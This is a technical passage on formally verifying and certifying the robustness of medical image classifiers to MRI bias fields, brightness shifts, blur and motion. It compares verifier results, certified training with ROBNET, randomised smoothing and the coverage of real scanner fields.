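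Having few inputs also saves time. Carrying the formulas forward for n inputs takes about as much computation as 2(n + 1) ordinary runs of the network. That is 34 runs for 16 coefficients, compared with 32,770 for independent noise on 16,384 pixels. A bias field for a three-dimensional scan, with the same powers along each axis, would need 64 coefficients and so 130 runs, usually of a much larger network.

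### Splitting the range

A verifier can tighten loose bounds by cutting the range into pieces. In the two-pixel example, even the interval method succeeds after one cut. If a₀ lies between 0.9 and 1.0, the first pixel is at least 0.45 and the second is at most 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44, so the score is at least 0.01. If a₀ lies between 1.0 and 1.1, the first pixel is at least 0.50 and the second is at most 0.48, so the score is at least 0.02. The two pieces cover the whole range and the score is positive in both, so the answer is always "diseased".

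Halving the range of each of the 16 coefficients once would create 65,536 pieces. Verifiers therefore split one coefficient's range at a time and continue only with the pieces they have not yet settled. Pixel noise has far too many inputs for this to work well, so verifiers usually split on individual ReLUs, treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases.

Each attempt has one of three outcomes:

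- **Robust:** in every piece, the correct class is certain to score higher than each of the others.
- **Counterexample:** the verifier has found particular coefficients that change the label.
- **Unknown:** time or memory ran out before the verifier reached either result.

Anyone can check a counterexample by applying the bias field to the image and running the classifier. A "robust" result is harder to check because it depends on the verifier's program being correct. Verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers, and a rounding error could make the result wrong if a bound is only just above zero.

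### A floor and a ceiling

Proofs and counterexamples limit worst-case accuracy from opposite sides:

proved robust / N ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ 1 − (wrong on the original + counterexamples) / N

where N is the number of test images. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 scans correctly, and a verifier proves 60 of them robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and leaves 10 unknown. Worst-case accuracy is then between 60% and 70%. If a separate gradient search finds damaging fields for 4 of the unknown scans, the ceiling falls to 66%. If a longer run of the verifier proves 3 more, the floor, which is the certified accuracy, rises to 63%.

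The lower bound from a proof and the upper bound from a search must refer to the same classifier, images and range of fields. Tian and colleagues' search on chest X-rays had no firm limit on the gain, so a proof for a limited range could not close the gap below their upper bound of 54%.

### Bias-field proofs on photographs and MRI

Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues built their method into VeriNetBF, an extension of the verifier VeriNet. They added input splitting, a first pass with symbolic bounds and support for graphics processors. VeriNetBF could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), ImageNet (larger photographs) and fastMRI (scans from New York University). These figures don't measure the share of images that it proved robust. fastMRI was created for research on image reconstruction, so the result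 is mainly evidence that the method can be applied to MRI, and provides little evidence about the robustness of a diagnosis.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly how often such proofs succeed, with results for a bias-field task that the VeriNet team proposed. The classifier sorted CIFAR-10 photographs and had eight convolutional layers and about 45,000 neurons. The range was ε = 0.06, and each program had five minutes per image. The results imply that there were 72 images.

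| Program | Reported robust, with no contradiction | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 69 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriNet | 69 | 1 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Marabou | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CGDTest | 71 | 0 | 1 |
| VeraPak | 71 | 0 | 1 |

The α,β-CROWN results show that the classifier's worst-case accuracy on these images is between 69/72 (96%) and 71/72 (99%). The exact value is uncertain because the verifier could not decide two images. With nnenum alone, the lower bound would have been 6% for the same classifier and images. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a weak verifier rather than a fragile classifier.

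CGDTest and VeraPak reported the most images as robust, but each was wrong about one. CGDTest uses gradients to search for a counterexample, and VeraPak tested individual points in the range. Neither method can prove that an image is robust across a continuous range, so both programs in effect reported an image as robust when they had found no failure. They were usually right, and CGDTest scored 731 points on the task against 736 for the winner, even after a 100-point penalty for its mistake. If the classifier were used in medicine, though, the one wrong answer would matter most of the 72 answers.

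The high lower bound applies to 32 × 32 pixel photographs with mild fields, in which the highest gain is at most 7% above the lowest. For a medium-sized network, verifiers can prove or disprove that the answer stays the same in nearly all such cases within minutes, but this is not evidence about a brain scan with a "20%" or "40%" field.

Preprocessing also limits the proofs. The extra layer applies the field just before the image enters the network. If a hospital's software first divides each scan by its standard deviation, the field changes that standard deviation too, so the network's input is no longer a weighted sum of the coefficients. N4 is even harder to include because it estimates the field in repeated rounds, so in a pipeline with N4, such a proof covers only the bias that remains after correction.

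Such normalisation cancels a uniform change in gain, so a counterexample that is mostly a uniform change could not occur in the clinic. Dropping the constant term from the range would avoid these false alarms and leave the verifier more time for uneven fields.

### Brightness shifts on small X-rays and skin images

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam applied two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, to small medical image classifiers. The images were chest X-rays with and without pneumonia and photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, all reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. For each type of image they trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 83% for the X-rays and 69% to 71% for the skin images.

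Besides pixel noise, they tested brightness shifts, which add one number β to all pixels:

x′ = clip(x + β), with β between −b and b

A brightness shift, the simplest additive field, has a single coefficient and cannot represent a gradient across the image. The experiment used two sizes of each change, 20 correctly classified images per setting and two verifiers, for a total of 640 runs.

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam count 416 robust results, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns. Their comparison of the two verifiers implies slightly different totals of 406, 160 and 74, so the figures are approximate. In that comparison, the verifiers never contradicted each other on the 320 problems:

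| | Robust | Counterexample | Unknown | Share of images correct in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 200 | 49 | 71 | 62.5% to 84.7% |
| α,β-CROWN | 206 | 111 | 3 | 64.4% to 65.3% |

The last column gives the floor and ceiling for all 320 problems together. With Marabou alone, the networks' failure rate could have been anywhere from 15% to 37%. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 71 cases that Marabou could not, and 62 of the 68 were failures. Treating Marabou's unknown results as probably robust would therefore have been a serious mistake.

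Brightness shifts produced 106 of the counterexamples and noise produced 39, but the shifts were larger. The limit on brightness shifts was 5 or 10 grey levels out of 255 for both X-rays and skin images, while the limit on noise was 1 or 3 levels for X-rays and 3 or 5 for skin images.

On the skin images, with both perturbations limited to 5 levels, verification of the convolutional network found 21 counterexamples under brightness shifts and 14 under noise. However, 22 of the 40 noise runs ended as unknown, compared with 11 for brightness. Every 5-level shift is also a permitted pattern of 5-level noise, so any image with a damaging shift must fail under noise too, and the verifiers evidently missed some of those failures. Noise was therefore harder to resolve at this size, contrary to the study's conclusion that brightness shifts make verification more difficult.

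For the fully connected network, there were 7 counterexamples under brightness shifts and 6 under noise, with no unknown results. These counts cannot both be right if both tests used the same images. An odd count is also impossible if every image went through both verifiers and the verifiers always agreed. Either the sets of images differed or there is a mistake in the runs or the counts. The discrepancy is small, but a proof is useful only if its results are recorded reliably, and simple logical checks like these can reveal errors that would not show up in accuracy figures.

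### Blur

Blurring an image replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The grid of weights is known as a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use the fact that for a fixed image, the result depends linearly on these weights. If P∗x is the fully blurred image, they define the range as

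x′ = x + z · (P∗x − x), with z between 0 and a chosen strength of at most 1

The image is unchanged at z = 0 and fully blurred at z = 1. Because z is the only input, a single extra layer again turns the problem into one that standard verifiers accept, and input splitting works especially well.

They tested an 11.7-million-parameter version of ResNet18, a widely used image network, on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs that it classified correctly. The table shows for how many photographs they proved robustness.

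| Kernel width (pixels) | Greatest strength | Box blur | Diagonal motion blur (45°) | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 17 | 40 |

The verifier found a counterexample for each of the other 40 photographs and left none unknown. The network's answer therefore stays the same under every box blur in the widest range for exactly 10 of the 50 photographs. This network was far larger than the small networks in the medical study, where many problems that varied a single brightness number ended as unknown. The difference in results may come from how the verifiers handled the single input and from the time limit, which was 30 minutes per problem here and two minutes for Marabou.

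An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed let each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood. This covers every blur of a given width, but also many patterns that no blur could produce. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran it on the same ResNet18, it proved none of the 50 photographs robust, even at a width of 3. Describing an artefact precisely can thus raise the share of images proved robust from none to nearly all.

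The formula is limited for medical use because intermediate values of z mix the sharp image with a fully blurred one, which differs from a moderately blurred image. A proof for a 9-pixel kernel therefore doesn't automatically cover a 5-pixel blur. The tests also included no medical images, and a 9-pixel kernel spans more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 photograph, much more than the blur in a usable scan.

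In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues extended this approach to filters and timing changes in sound recordings and electrocardiograms, and to motion blur in photographs. Their program, VeriS, settled 4,289 of 5,508 problems. They describe this as verifying 78% of the cases, but 760 of the settled problems were counterexamples, so VeriS proved robustness in 64%. For photographs with the full range of blur strengths, it produced 202 proofs and 294 counterexamples, and timed out on 44 problems.

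A classifier can be robust to two artefacts separately but not to both at once. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) combines blur with independent pixel noise. Depending on the motion-blur angle, it reports between 156 and 185 proofs for blur alone, but only between 53 and 126 for the combination. Adding noise widens the range of perturbations, so some images have real counterexamples that blur alone could not produce. The noise also brings back thousands of independent inputs, which makes proofs harder to find for the images that remain robust.

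### Why ghosting and patient motion are harder

Gibbs ringing should be about as easy to encode as blur. Cutting off the outer part of k-space is a fixed linear operation, so a verifier could use the same formula with the truncated image in place of P∗x. The main complication is the scanner's magnitude step.

A very simple model of ghosting is also within reach. When Mielcarz and colleagues weaken every third line of k-space by a factor α, the image before the magnitude step is

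v(r) = x(r) − ((1 − α)/3) · [ x(r) + x(r − N/3) + x(r + N/3) ]

where N is the width of the image and r the position along the affected axis. For a fixed scan this is linear in α, so one input is enough. The values are real numbers because the weakened lines lie symmetrically around the centre of k-space. The magnitude is then just the absolute value, and a verifier can rewrite it exactly:

|v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v)

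Duong and colleagues use this identity for their changes of timing because verifiers handle ReLUs much better than absolute values. In one comparison, the bounds for the two ReLUs were tighter than the usual bounds for the absolute value.

Real motion doesn't have this form. If the head shifts by a distance d, each k-space sample at frequency k is multiplied by exp(−2πi·k·d), which contains the sine and cosine of a multiple of d. Rotation moves the samples to other positions in k-space. When early and late samples come from different head positions, the image has both a real part p and an imaginary part q, and the scanner computes √(p² + q²). No finite combination of ReLUs reproduces this function exactly. A verifier would have to enclose the sines, cosines and square roots between straight lines, so the bounds would be loose before the first layer of the classifier.

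Movement over time also adds inputs. Simkó and colleagues divided their simulated scans into as many as 24 segments, each with its own head position. In two dimensions, each position needs two shifts and a rotation, so 24 segments need 72 numbers. Halving the range of each number only once would split the combined range into about 5 × 10²¹ pieces. A verifier, like a realistic simulator, would also need the order in which the scanner fills k-space.

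*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* addresses a related but simpler problem in robot vision, with proofs that cover changes in a camera's position. The method uses a three-dimensional model of the scene and bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the camera's movement. The resulting picture still shows the scene from a single viewpoint, whereas an MRI scan of a moving patient combines data from several positions in one image. None of the verification studies described here covers ghosting or patient motion in MRI. For those artefacts, tests and searches can lower the upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but no one has proven a lower bound above zero.

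## Building classifiers whose robustness can be proved

A verifier can fail to prove that a robust network is robust, because its bounds get looser with each layer. Certified training addresses this by changing the network instead of the verifier. During training, it calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over a whole range of altered images and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. Henriksen and Lomuscio were the first to do this for bias fields, with a program called ROBNET.

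### The training objective

ROBNET tries to solve

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of L( s_w(f_a · x), y ) ]

In this formula, w is the network's weights, x is a training image with correct label y, and A is the box of 16 field coefficients that a verifier would check. The inner part is the loss under the most damaging field in the box, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that loss small.

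Chen and colleagues' training on searched fields has the same form, but the search can miss the inner maximum, so the loss can reach zero while worse fields remain. Certified training replaces the search with a guaranteed upper limit on that maximum. When a suitable upper limit reaches zero for an image, no field in the box can change the image's label.

The robustness loss in ROBNET is

L_rob = Σ max over a in A of max( 0, Nᵢ(a) − N_y(a) ), summed over the wrong classes i

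where Nᵢ(a) is the score of class i under field a. Suppose that, for one slice, the three wrong classes can lead the correct one by at most −2, −0.5 and 0.3. The first two can never win, so they add nothing, and the loss is 0.3. If all three limits were negative, the slice would already have a proof and training would leave it alone. ROBNET minimises the ordinary loss on unaltered images plus α times the upper limit on L_rob, where α is a weight that the user chooses. It skips L_rob for images that the network currently gets wrong even without a field.

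Training starts with 200 ordinary epochs (passes through the training data). The range of fields then widens evenly from zero to its full size over 100 epochs, and another 100 epochs follow at lower learning rates.

### Two ways to calculate the upper limit

Both of ROBNET's methods finish with reversed symbolic interval propagation (RSIP). It starts from the network's output scores and works backwards, replacing each layer's outputs with formulas in that layer's inputs until only the field coefficients remain. At every ReLU, it needs lower and upper bounds on the input.

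RSIP-IBP gets those numbers from simple intervals (interval bound propagation, IBP), and RSIP-SSIP gets them from formulas carried forward through the network (standard symbolic interval propagation, SSIP). ROBNET's version of RSIP-SSIP also computes the intervals and keeps the tighter limits.

Intervals take less computation, but they suit bias fields badly. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that intervals give the same bounds for a uniform brightness shift of up to λ as for pixel noise of the same size. This follows because the layer that applies the shift adds the same number, between −λ and λ, to every pixel, but intervals record only that each pixel lies within λ of its original value. Pixel noise is defined by those same limits, so every later layer receives the same bounds in both cases.

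A single filter with weights wⱼ illustrates the effect on training. A brightness shift of up to λ can change the filter's output by at most λ·|Σwⱼ|, but interval bounds allow a change of λ·Σ|wⱼ|. If an edge detector adds four pixels on one side of an edge and subtracts four on the other, its weights sum to zero and a uniform shift has no effect on it, yet interval bounds let its output move by 8λ in either direction. Training then penalises the network for images that no brightness shift could produce, and an easy way to reduce the penalty is to shrink the edge detector's weights. This makes the network worse at finding outlines without making it more robust to brightness shifts. The theorem does not cover uneven fields, but Henriksen and Lomuscio expect the bounds to be loose there in the same way.

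Tighter limits might not have helped, because with pixel noise they often make training worse. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) set out to explain why. In a comparison from ETH SRI Lab's *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, plain intervals were the loosest of five methods but gave the highest certified accuracy, 86.8%, against 70.2% for the tightest. The explanation is that tighter methods can make the loss jump or bend sharply as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise. Intervals also start from an exact description of the altered images when the change is pixel noise, because each pixel varies independently. But with a bias field they lose most of the structure linking the pixels in the first step, and the extra looseness may outweigh the benefit of a smoother loss.

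Symbolic limits are practical to compute here because a field has so few coefficients. Carrying 16 coefficients forward takes 34 ordinary runs of the network. A training step of RSIP-SSIP also needs about one run for each of the four output limits and one for the ordinary loss, for a total of about 39.

### Results on brain tumour slices

The medical test used 7,023 MRI slices of 128 × 128 pixels in four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The network had nine layers and 17 million parameters. Henriksen and Lomuscio trained a separate network for each range of fields, ε. The ordinary network's accuracy was 97.8%.

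| ε | Ordinary training: certified | RSIP-IBP: accuracy | RSIP-IBP: certified | RSIP-SSIP: accuracy | RSIP-SSIP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 89.2% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 95.3% | 71.2% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 87.4% | 44.3% | 97.4% | 96.6% |

At the smallest range, the two methods perform about equally, and ordinary training is sufficient. At the largest, RSIP-SSIP loses 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and its robustness is proved for nearly every slice it classifies correctly. RSIP-IBP loses over ten points, and its robustness is proved for fewer than half of the slices.

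The 0.0% for ordinary training means that this way of calculating limits couldn't prove the network robust on any slice, not that a bias field can fool it on every slice. Henriksen and Lomuscio did not split the range into smaller pieces, as full verifiers do, or search for damaging fields, so the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy at ε = 40 could be anywhere from 0% to 97.8%. Worst-case accuracy lies between 44.3% and 87.4% for the RSIP-IBP network, and between 96.6% and 97.4% for the RSIP-SSIP network.

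The RSIP-SSIP network is thus certainly more robust than the RSIP-IBP one over this range. It is unknown whether it is also more robust than the ordinary network, or whether its robustness is only easier to prove. A gradient search for slices on which the ordinary network actually fails could have settled this with little compute. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a later paper on certified training, does include such a test and reports accuracy under a standard set of attacks alongside certified accuracy.

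In the RSIP-SSIP column, certified accuracy is higher at ε = 40 than at ε = 20, although the larger range contains the smaller one. A slice that is robust over the larger range is also robust over the smaller one, so the network trained for ε = 40 would have a worst-case accuracy of at least 96.6% at ε = 20, which is higher than the accuracy certified for the network trained for ε = 20. Differences of two or three points between neighbouring rows may therefore reflect chance variation in training. The slight gains in accuracy over the ordinary network, such as 98.0% against 97.8%, may be due to longer training, since the certified networks were trained for twice as many epochs.

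An epoch took about 5 seconds with ordinary training, 59–63 seconds with RSIP-IBP and 136–145 seconds with RSIP-SSIP. The 200 epochs of certified training therefore took about eight hours with RSIP-SSIP on one graphics card. That is a modest amount of time for small slices, but training on three-dimensional scans would take much longer.

### How strong the fields were

Henriksen and Lomuscio give no unit for the ε values of 1 to 40, so the physical strength of the fields is uncertain. They define the box of coefficients as in the verification study, so ε = 1, read literally, would include a completely black image for every slice. A network gives a black image only one label, so it could not be proved robust on slices from four classes, and certified accuracy could not reach 98%.

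The limit ε = 40 has two other plausible readings. It could mean 40/255, or 0.16, because papers on pixel noise usually write limits as fractions of 255, the number of steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. It could also be a percentage, which would make it 0.40. The table shows how uneven a single field could be under each reading.

| Reading of ε = 40 | Constant coefficient | Highest ÷ lowest gain, any field | Highest ÷ lowest gain, left-to-right fields |
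|---|---|---|---|
| 40/255 | 0.84 to 1.16 | up to 1.23 | up to 1.04 |
| 40% | 0.60 to 1.40 | up to 3.0 | up to 1.15 |

For comparison, the highest gain in a "20%" field is 1.22 times the lowest. Under either reading, the range excludes a field of that strength that changes steadily from left to right, which is roughly what a coil on one side of the head would produce. The larger ratios in the third column require all 15 varying coefficients to act in the same direction, and most of the change is then close to one corner of the image. The 96.6% is a strong result for the stated box of coefficients, but it does not show robustness to ordinary scanner fields.

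### The same methods on photographs

The paper's headline figure, "up to 31% higher certified robustness", comes from the CIFAR-10 photographs and not from MRI. It compares 66.1% for RSIP-SSIP with 35.2% for RSIP-IBP on a medium-sized network, each with its best value of α, so the gain is 31 percentage points. On the MRI slices the gap at ε = 40 was 52 points. (One sentence in the paper's summary of results swaps the names of the two methods, but the tables leave no doubt about which did better.)

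With ε = 40 and α = 1, the results for three sizes of network were:

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary: accuracy / certified | RSIP-IBP: accuracy / certified | RSIP-SSIP: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 215,000 parameters | 75.6% / 9.5% | 51.2% / 41.2% | 72.5% / 56.4% |
| Medium, 2.5 million | 82.9% / 0.0% | 46.3% / 35.2% | 76.6% / 62.9% |
| Large, 17 million | 85.9% / 0.0% | 44.8% / 34.3% | 79.2% / 65.9% |

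A larger network improved RSIP-SSIP's results and worsened RSIP-IBP's, as one would expect if intervals become looser as networks grow. Training time also increased, and the large network took 703 seconds per epoch with RSIP-SSIP, compared with 31 for ordinary training. Raising α from 0.25 to 4 on the medium network increased RSIP-SSIP's certified accuracy from 58.6% to 66.1% and left its ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

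On photographs, even the better method of certified training lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points, and more than ten points of the remaining accuracy came from images for which robustness was not proved. On the brain slices, both figures were below one point, which may be partly because the brain slices are an easier test.

It is also an unusual test for this field, because certified training still relies mostly on pixel noise and small everyday images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced set of photographs in 200 classes). *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) similarly argues that current verification guarantees cover only a narrow part of what can happen while an image forms.

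### Where the brain slices came from

Pandurangan, Gowri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward reliable computer-aided brain tumor diagnosis*, describe a public collection with the same four classes and the same number of slices, 7,023, so it is almost certainly the one ROBNET used. It merges three older collections. All 2,000 slices without a tumour come from Br35H, and all 5,023 slices with a tumour come from the other two, Figshare and SARTAJ.

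A network can therefore label an image "no tumour" by recognising that it came from Br35H. Glocker and colleagues showed how high such a shortcut can push accuracy in an experiment where all the women came from one study and all the men from another. Bias fields would do little to disrupt this shortcut. A multiplicative field leaves black pixels black, so the outline of the head, its position in the frame and the width of the border are the same under every field in the box. If the collections differ in framing, a network that relied on framing could be accurate and provably robust without having learned anything about disease.

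The shortcut cannot explain the whole result. About 28% of the slices have no tumour. If the test set had the same mix, and the RSIP-SSIP network classified all of those slices correctly, it must still have classified about 96% of the tumour slices correctly to reach 97.4% overall. But telling the tumours apart may also be fairly easy. Pandurangan and colleagues point out that pituitary tumours can be recognised by their location alone, which smooth fields don't change. Their own network had only about 107,000 parameters and reached 96.6% accuracy with a simple classifier on top.

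Slices from one patient could also be in both the training and the test set. Neighbouring slices of a scan look much alike, so a split by slice lets a network recognise patients, as a split by scan apparently did in *BrainDINO*. Pandurangan and colleagues made sure that no image was in both sets, but they describe splitting by image, not by patient. Henriksen and Lomuscio do not say how they divided the slices. Duplicate slices would inflate the score in the same way. It is unknown how much either problem contributed.

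The collection can't be used to test on a new scanner either, because the machine, field strength and settings behind each image cannot be recovered. The bias fields already present in the images are known only roughly. Pandurangan and colleagues estimate that brightness gradients from the coils have a wavelength of 50 to 70 pixels in slices 256 pixels wide, or about four or five cycles across the image. ROBNET's cubic polynomials could not reproduce such a pattern, because they can change direction at most twice along a row. But that pattern is very fine for a bias field, so the estimate probably includes some anatomy.

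Both Henriksen and Lomuscio list the verification company Safe Intelligence as an affiliation, so they have a commercial interest in proofs being practical. Others can check the counts in their tables by rerunning the bounds, so this interest is no reason to doubt those counts, but it is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the work on scans with known patients and scanners.

### Guarantees from a vote

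Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, the vote cannot change as long as the change to the image is smaller than

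R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates p from a sample. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 2.46σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, R rises only to 3.81σ. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses sample sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 per image.

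Guarantees obtained by adding noise to pixels cover changes far too small for scanner effects. On handwritten digits, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) lists a certified accuracy of 22% at radius R = 1 for the original method and 93% for one of the best later methods, whose accuracy falls to 40% at R = 2.25. In a slice of 128 × 128 pixels, brightening every pixel by 1% of the full range is a change of 1.28 in L2 norm.

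For brightness, contrast and gamma, it is better to randomise the setting itself than the pixels. Two brightness shifts in a row add up to a single shift. Two contrast changes multiply, so their logarithms add. The same is true of gamma, because raising a brightness to the power γ₁ and then γ₂ is the same as raising it to γ₁γ₂. The program can therefore draw one random number per copy and apply the formula for R to that number. If it varies the logarithm of gamma with σ = 0.2 and all 1,000 copies agree, the vote is safe for every gamma from 0.61 to 1.64.

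The same argument works for bias fields like those TorchIO simulates, where the gain is the exponential of a polynomial, because multiplying two such fields adds their coefficients. Suppose the program multiplies each copy of a scan by a random field whose 20 coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.1, and all 1,000 copies get the same label. R is then about 0.25. A left-to-right field that raises the gain by a factor of 1.22, as a "20%" field does, needs a single coefficient of 0.10, and a "40%" field needs 0.20. Both are below R, so the guarantee covers them. Getting the votes to agree is hard, though, because these random fields typically change the gain in a corner of the volume by a factor of about 1.6.

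Smoothing over the field also avoids an obstacle to bound propagation, because its formula holds for any program that turns a scan into a label. That program can include N4, skull removal and normalisation, provided the random field multiplies the raw scan and nothing clips the values first. However, a hospital would have to run N4 and the network a thousand times for each patient, and the guarantee would apply only to the vote over those runs, not to any single run. No one seems to have published such a test on MRI.

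*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that probabilistic guarantees are not enough where safety is critical, because some certificates will be false. At 99.9% confidence, up to about one image in a thousand could get a false guarantee. That matters for a system that makes millions of decisions without supervision, but it adds little risk to a diagnostic classifier that is already wrong on several scans in a hundred, and more copies can reduce that risk further.

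### Medical uses, and guarantees about confidence

Medical applications of smoothing have so far mostly dealt with pixel noise. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) mention two earlier applications, one that verifies segmentation and one that combines smoothing with image-generating models to resist noise and changes in the data. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* builds the randomness into the network's layers, and its tests include chest X-rays and skin lesions. Its certificates again cover changes up to a limit on their total size over all pixels, which suits noise better than a smooth gain.

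*CalCErt* itself does not use smoothing. It addresses calibration, because a label can stay correct while the classifier's confidence in it becomes badly wrong. Fillioux and colleagues sort test images into bins by confidence and, for each bin, limit the gap between average confidence and accuracy when every image may change by up to R:

gap ≤ C + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ) + L·R

C is the gap on unaltered images, m is the number of images in the bin, δ is the accepted chance of error (0.05), and L is the fastest rate at which confidence changes with the image. For a bin with 100 images, the middle term alone is 0.14.

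This would be a guarantee if L were the fastest rate anywhere within the allowed range. *CalCErt* instead uses the gradient at the original images, which can be lower, so the limit is an estimate rather than a guarantee. On eight sets of small medical images, between 90% and 99% of the bins stayed within the limit for vision transformers, compared with less than half for simpler methods. On three sets where the test images differed from those used to calculate the limits, as they might after a change of hospital, the share was often around 60%, and for ResNet18 it fell as low as 23%.

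The limits are also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they were typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the actual gap, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. R was only 0.1, and even in a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, a uniform brightness change of that size is less than one grey level out of 255.

### Training against blur

Certified training has begun to cover blur as well as brightness. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) addresses motion blur from a shaking camera, which can make a vision system miss an object. Brückner and Lomuscio's encoding, in which one number sets the strength of a blur, could be combined with ROBNET's approach. A blur would then need one input, compared with 16 for a bias field, and a training step for four classes would take about 9 ordinary runs of the network instead of 39.

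MRI blur from thick slices or signal decay would fit this scheme because it has the same mathematical form as blur in a photograph, although the weights differ from those of a moving camera. Patient motion does not fit, because a moving head produces ghosts that may lie far from the original. Camera shake smears each point along a short path, since the camera adds up light during the exposure. A network with certified robustness to camera shake would therefore have no guarantee against ghosts from patient motion.

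## What a proof adds to accuracy on held-out scanners

A test on a scanner left out of training exposes a classifier to everything about that machine at once, including its bias field, tissue contrast, noise and patients, but it covers only the few machines tested. A proof covers every bias field in a range, including fields that no test contained, but no other kind of change. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam describe verification as a complement to testing on a finite set of images. No published diagnostic classifier seems to have both a bias-field proof and a test on a new scanner, so the case for combining them is still mostly theoretical.

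### How little five scanners can show

Suppose a developer draws n scanners at random from all those in use, and the classifier passes on every one, for example by reaching a balanced accuracy of 80%. If it would fail on a share p of all scanners, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest share of failures compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Scanners tested, all passed | Share of scanners that could still fail |
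|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If one scanner fails, the developer needs 93 scanners instead of 59 to bring the limit down to 5%. Adding patients doesn't lower the limit. Testing a thousand patients on five scanners measures accuracy precisely on those five, but up to 45% of all scanners could still fail. The formula also assumes a random draw, whereas the scanners in a real study often share a manufacturer or a protocol.

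### Linking the proof to real scanners

A proof needs no sample of scanners, but its practical value depends on its coverage, the share of real bias fields that fall inside its range. To measure coverage, an experimenter would estimate the field on scans from many machines, fit the proof's 16 polynomial coefficients to each field, and count the fields whose coefficients all lie within the proof's limits. The scans need no diagnoses, so scans from healthy volunteers or unlabelled hospital archives would be enough. Measuring coverage on 59 scanners is therefore much easier than testing diagnostic accuracy on them.

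Suppose that the bias field is the only thing that changes. The classifier is certain to get a scan right if the proof holds for the underlying image and the new field lies in the range. In the worst case, the images without a proof and the fields outside the range affect different scans, so

accuracy ≥ certified accuracy + coverage − 1

Henriksen and Lomuscio certified 96.6% of their brain slices over their widest range of bias fields. If that range covered the bias fields of 90% of slices from held-out scanners, accuracy under a change of bias field alone would be at least 86.6%, even in the worst case, where no uncertified slice also has a bias field outside the range. If the two problems occurred independently, the figure would be 96.6% × 90% = 86.9%, only 0.3 percentage points higher.

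This bound would help to interpret a poor result at a new hospital. If the classifier scored 70% there, at least 16.6 percentage points of the fall would have to involve something other than the bias field, such as contrast or the mix of patients.

The bound assumes that the new patients resemble the test patients, that the correct labels stay the same and that the hospital prepares its images in the same way. It also treats the 90% and the certified accuracy as exact, although both are estimates. If the 90% came from 100 independent scans, the lower end of its 95% interval would be about 82%, which would reduce the guarantee to 79% before allowing for error in the certified accuracy. Scans from one machine have similar fields, so 100 scans from two machines would contain much less information than 100 independent scans.

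Real fields are also not exact polynomials. The verifier could let every pixel vary by the size of the leftover error, but this would bring back the thousands of independent inputs that the polynomial avoids.

### Why coverage may be low

The current range probably excludes most ordinary fields, because the proof measures position from one corner of the image. Let s run from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and take a gentle field that is 10% brighter in the middle than at the edges:

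f(s) = 1 + 0.4s − 0.4s²

The two coefficients are large but nearly cancel. Henriksen and Lomuscio limit each to ε/15, which is 0.027 even if their widest setting means 40%. Within that limit, a field of this shape can be at most 0.7% brighter in the middle. Including the 10% field would require an ε of 6, which would also let the constant term range from −5 to 7.

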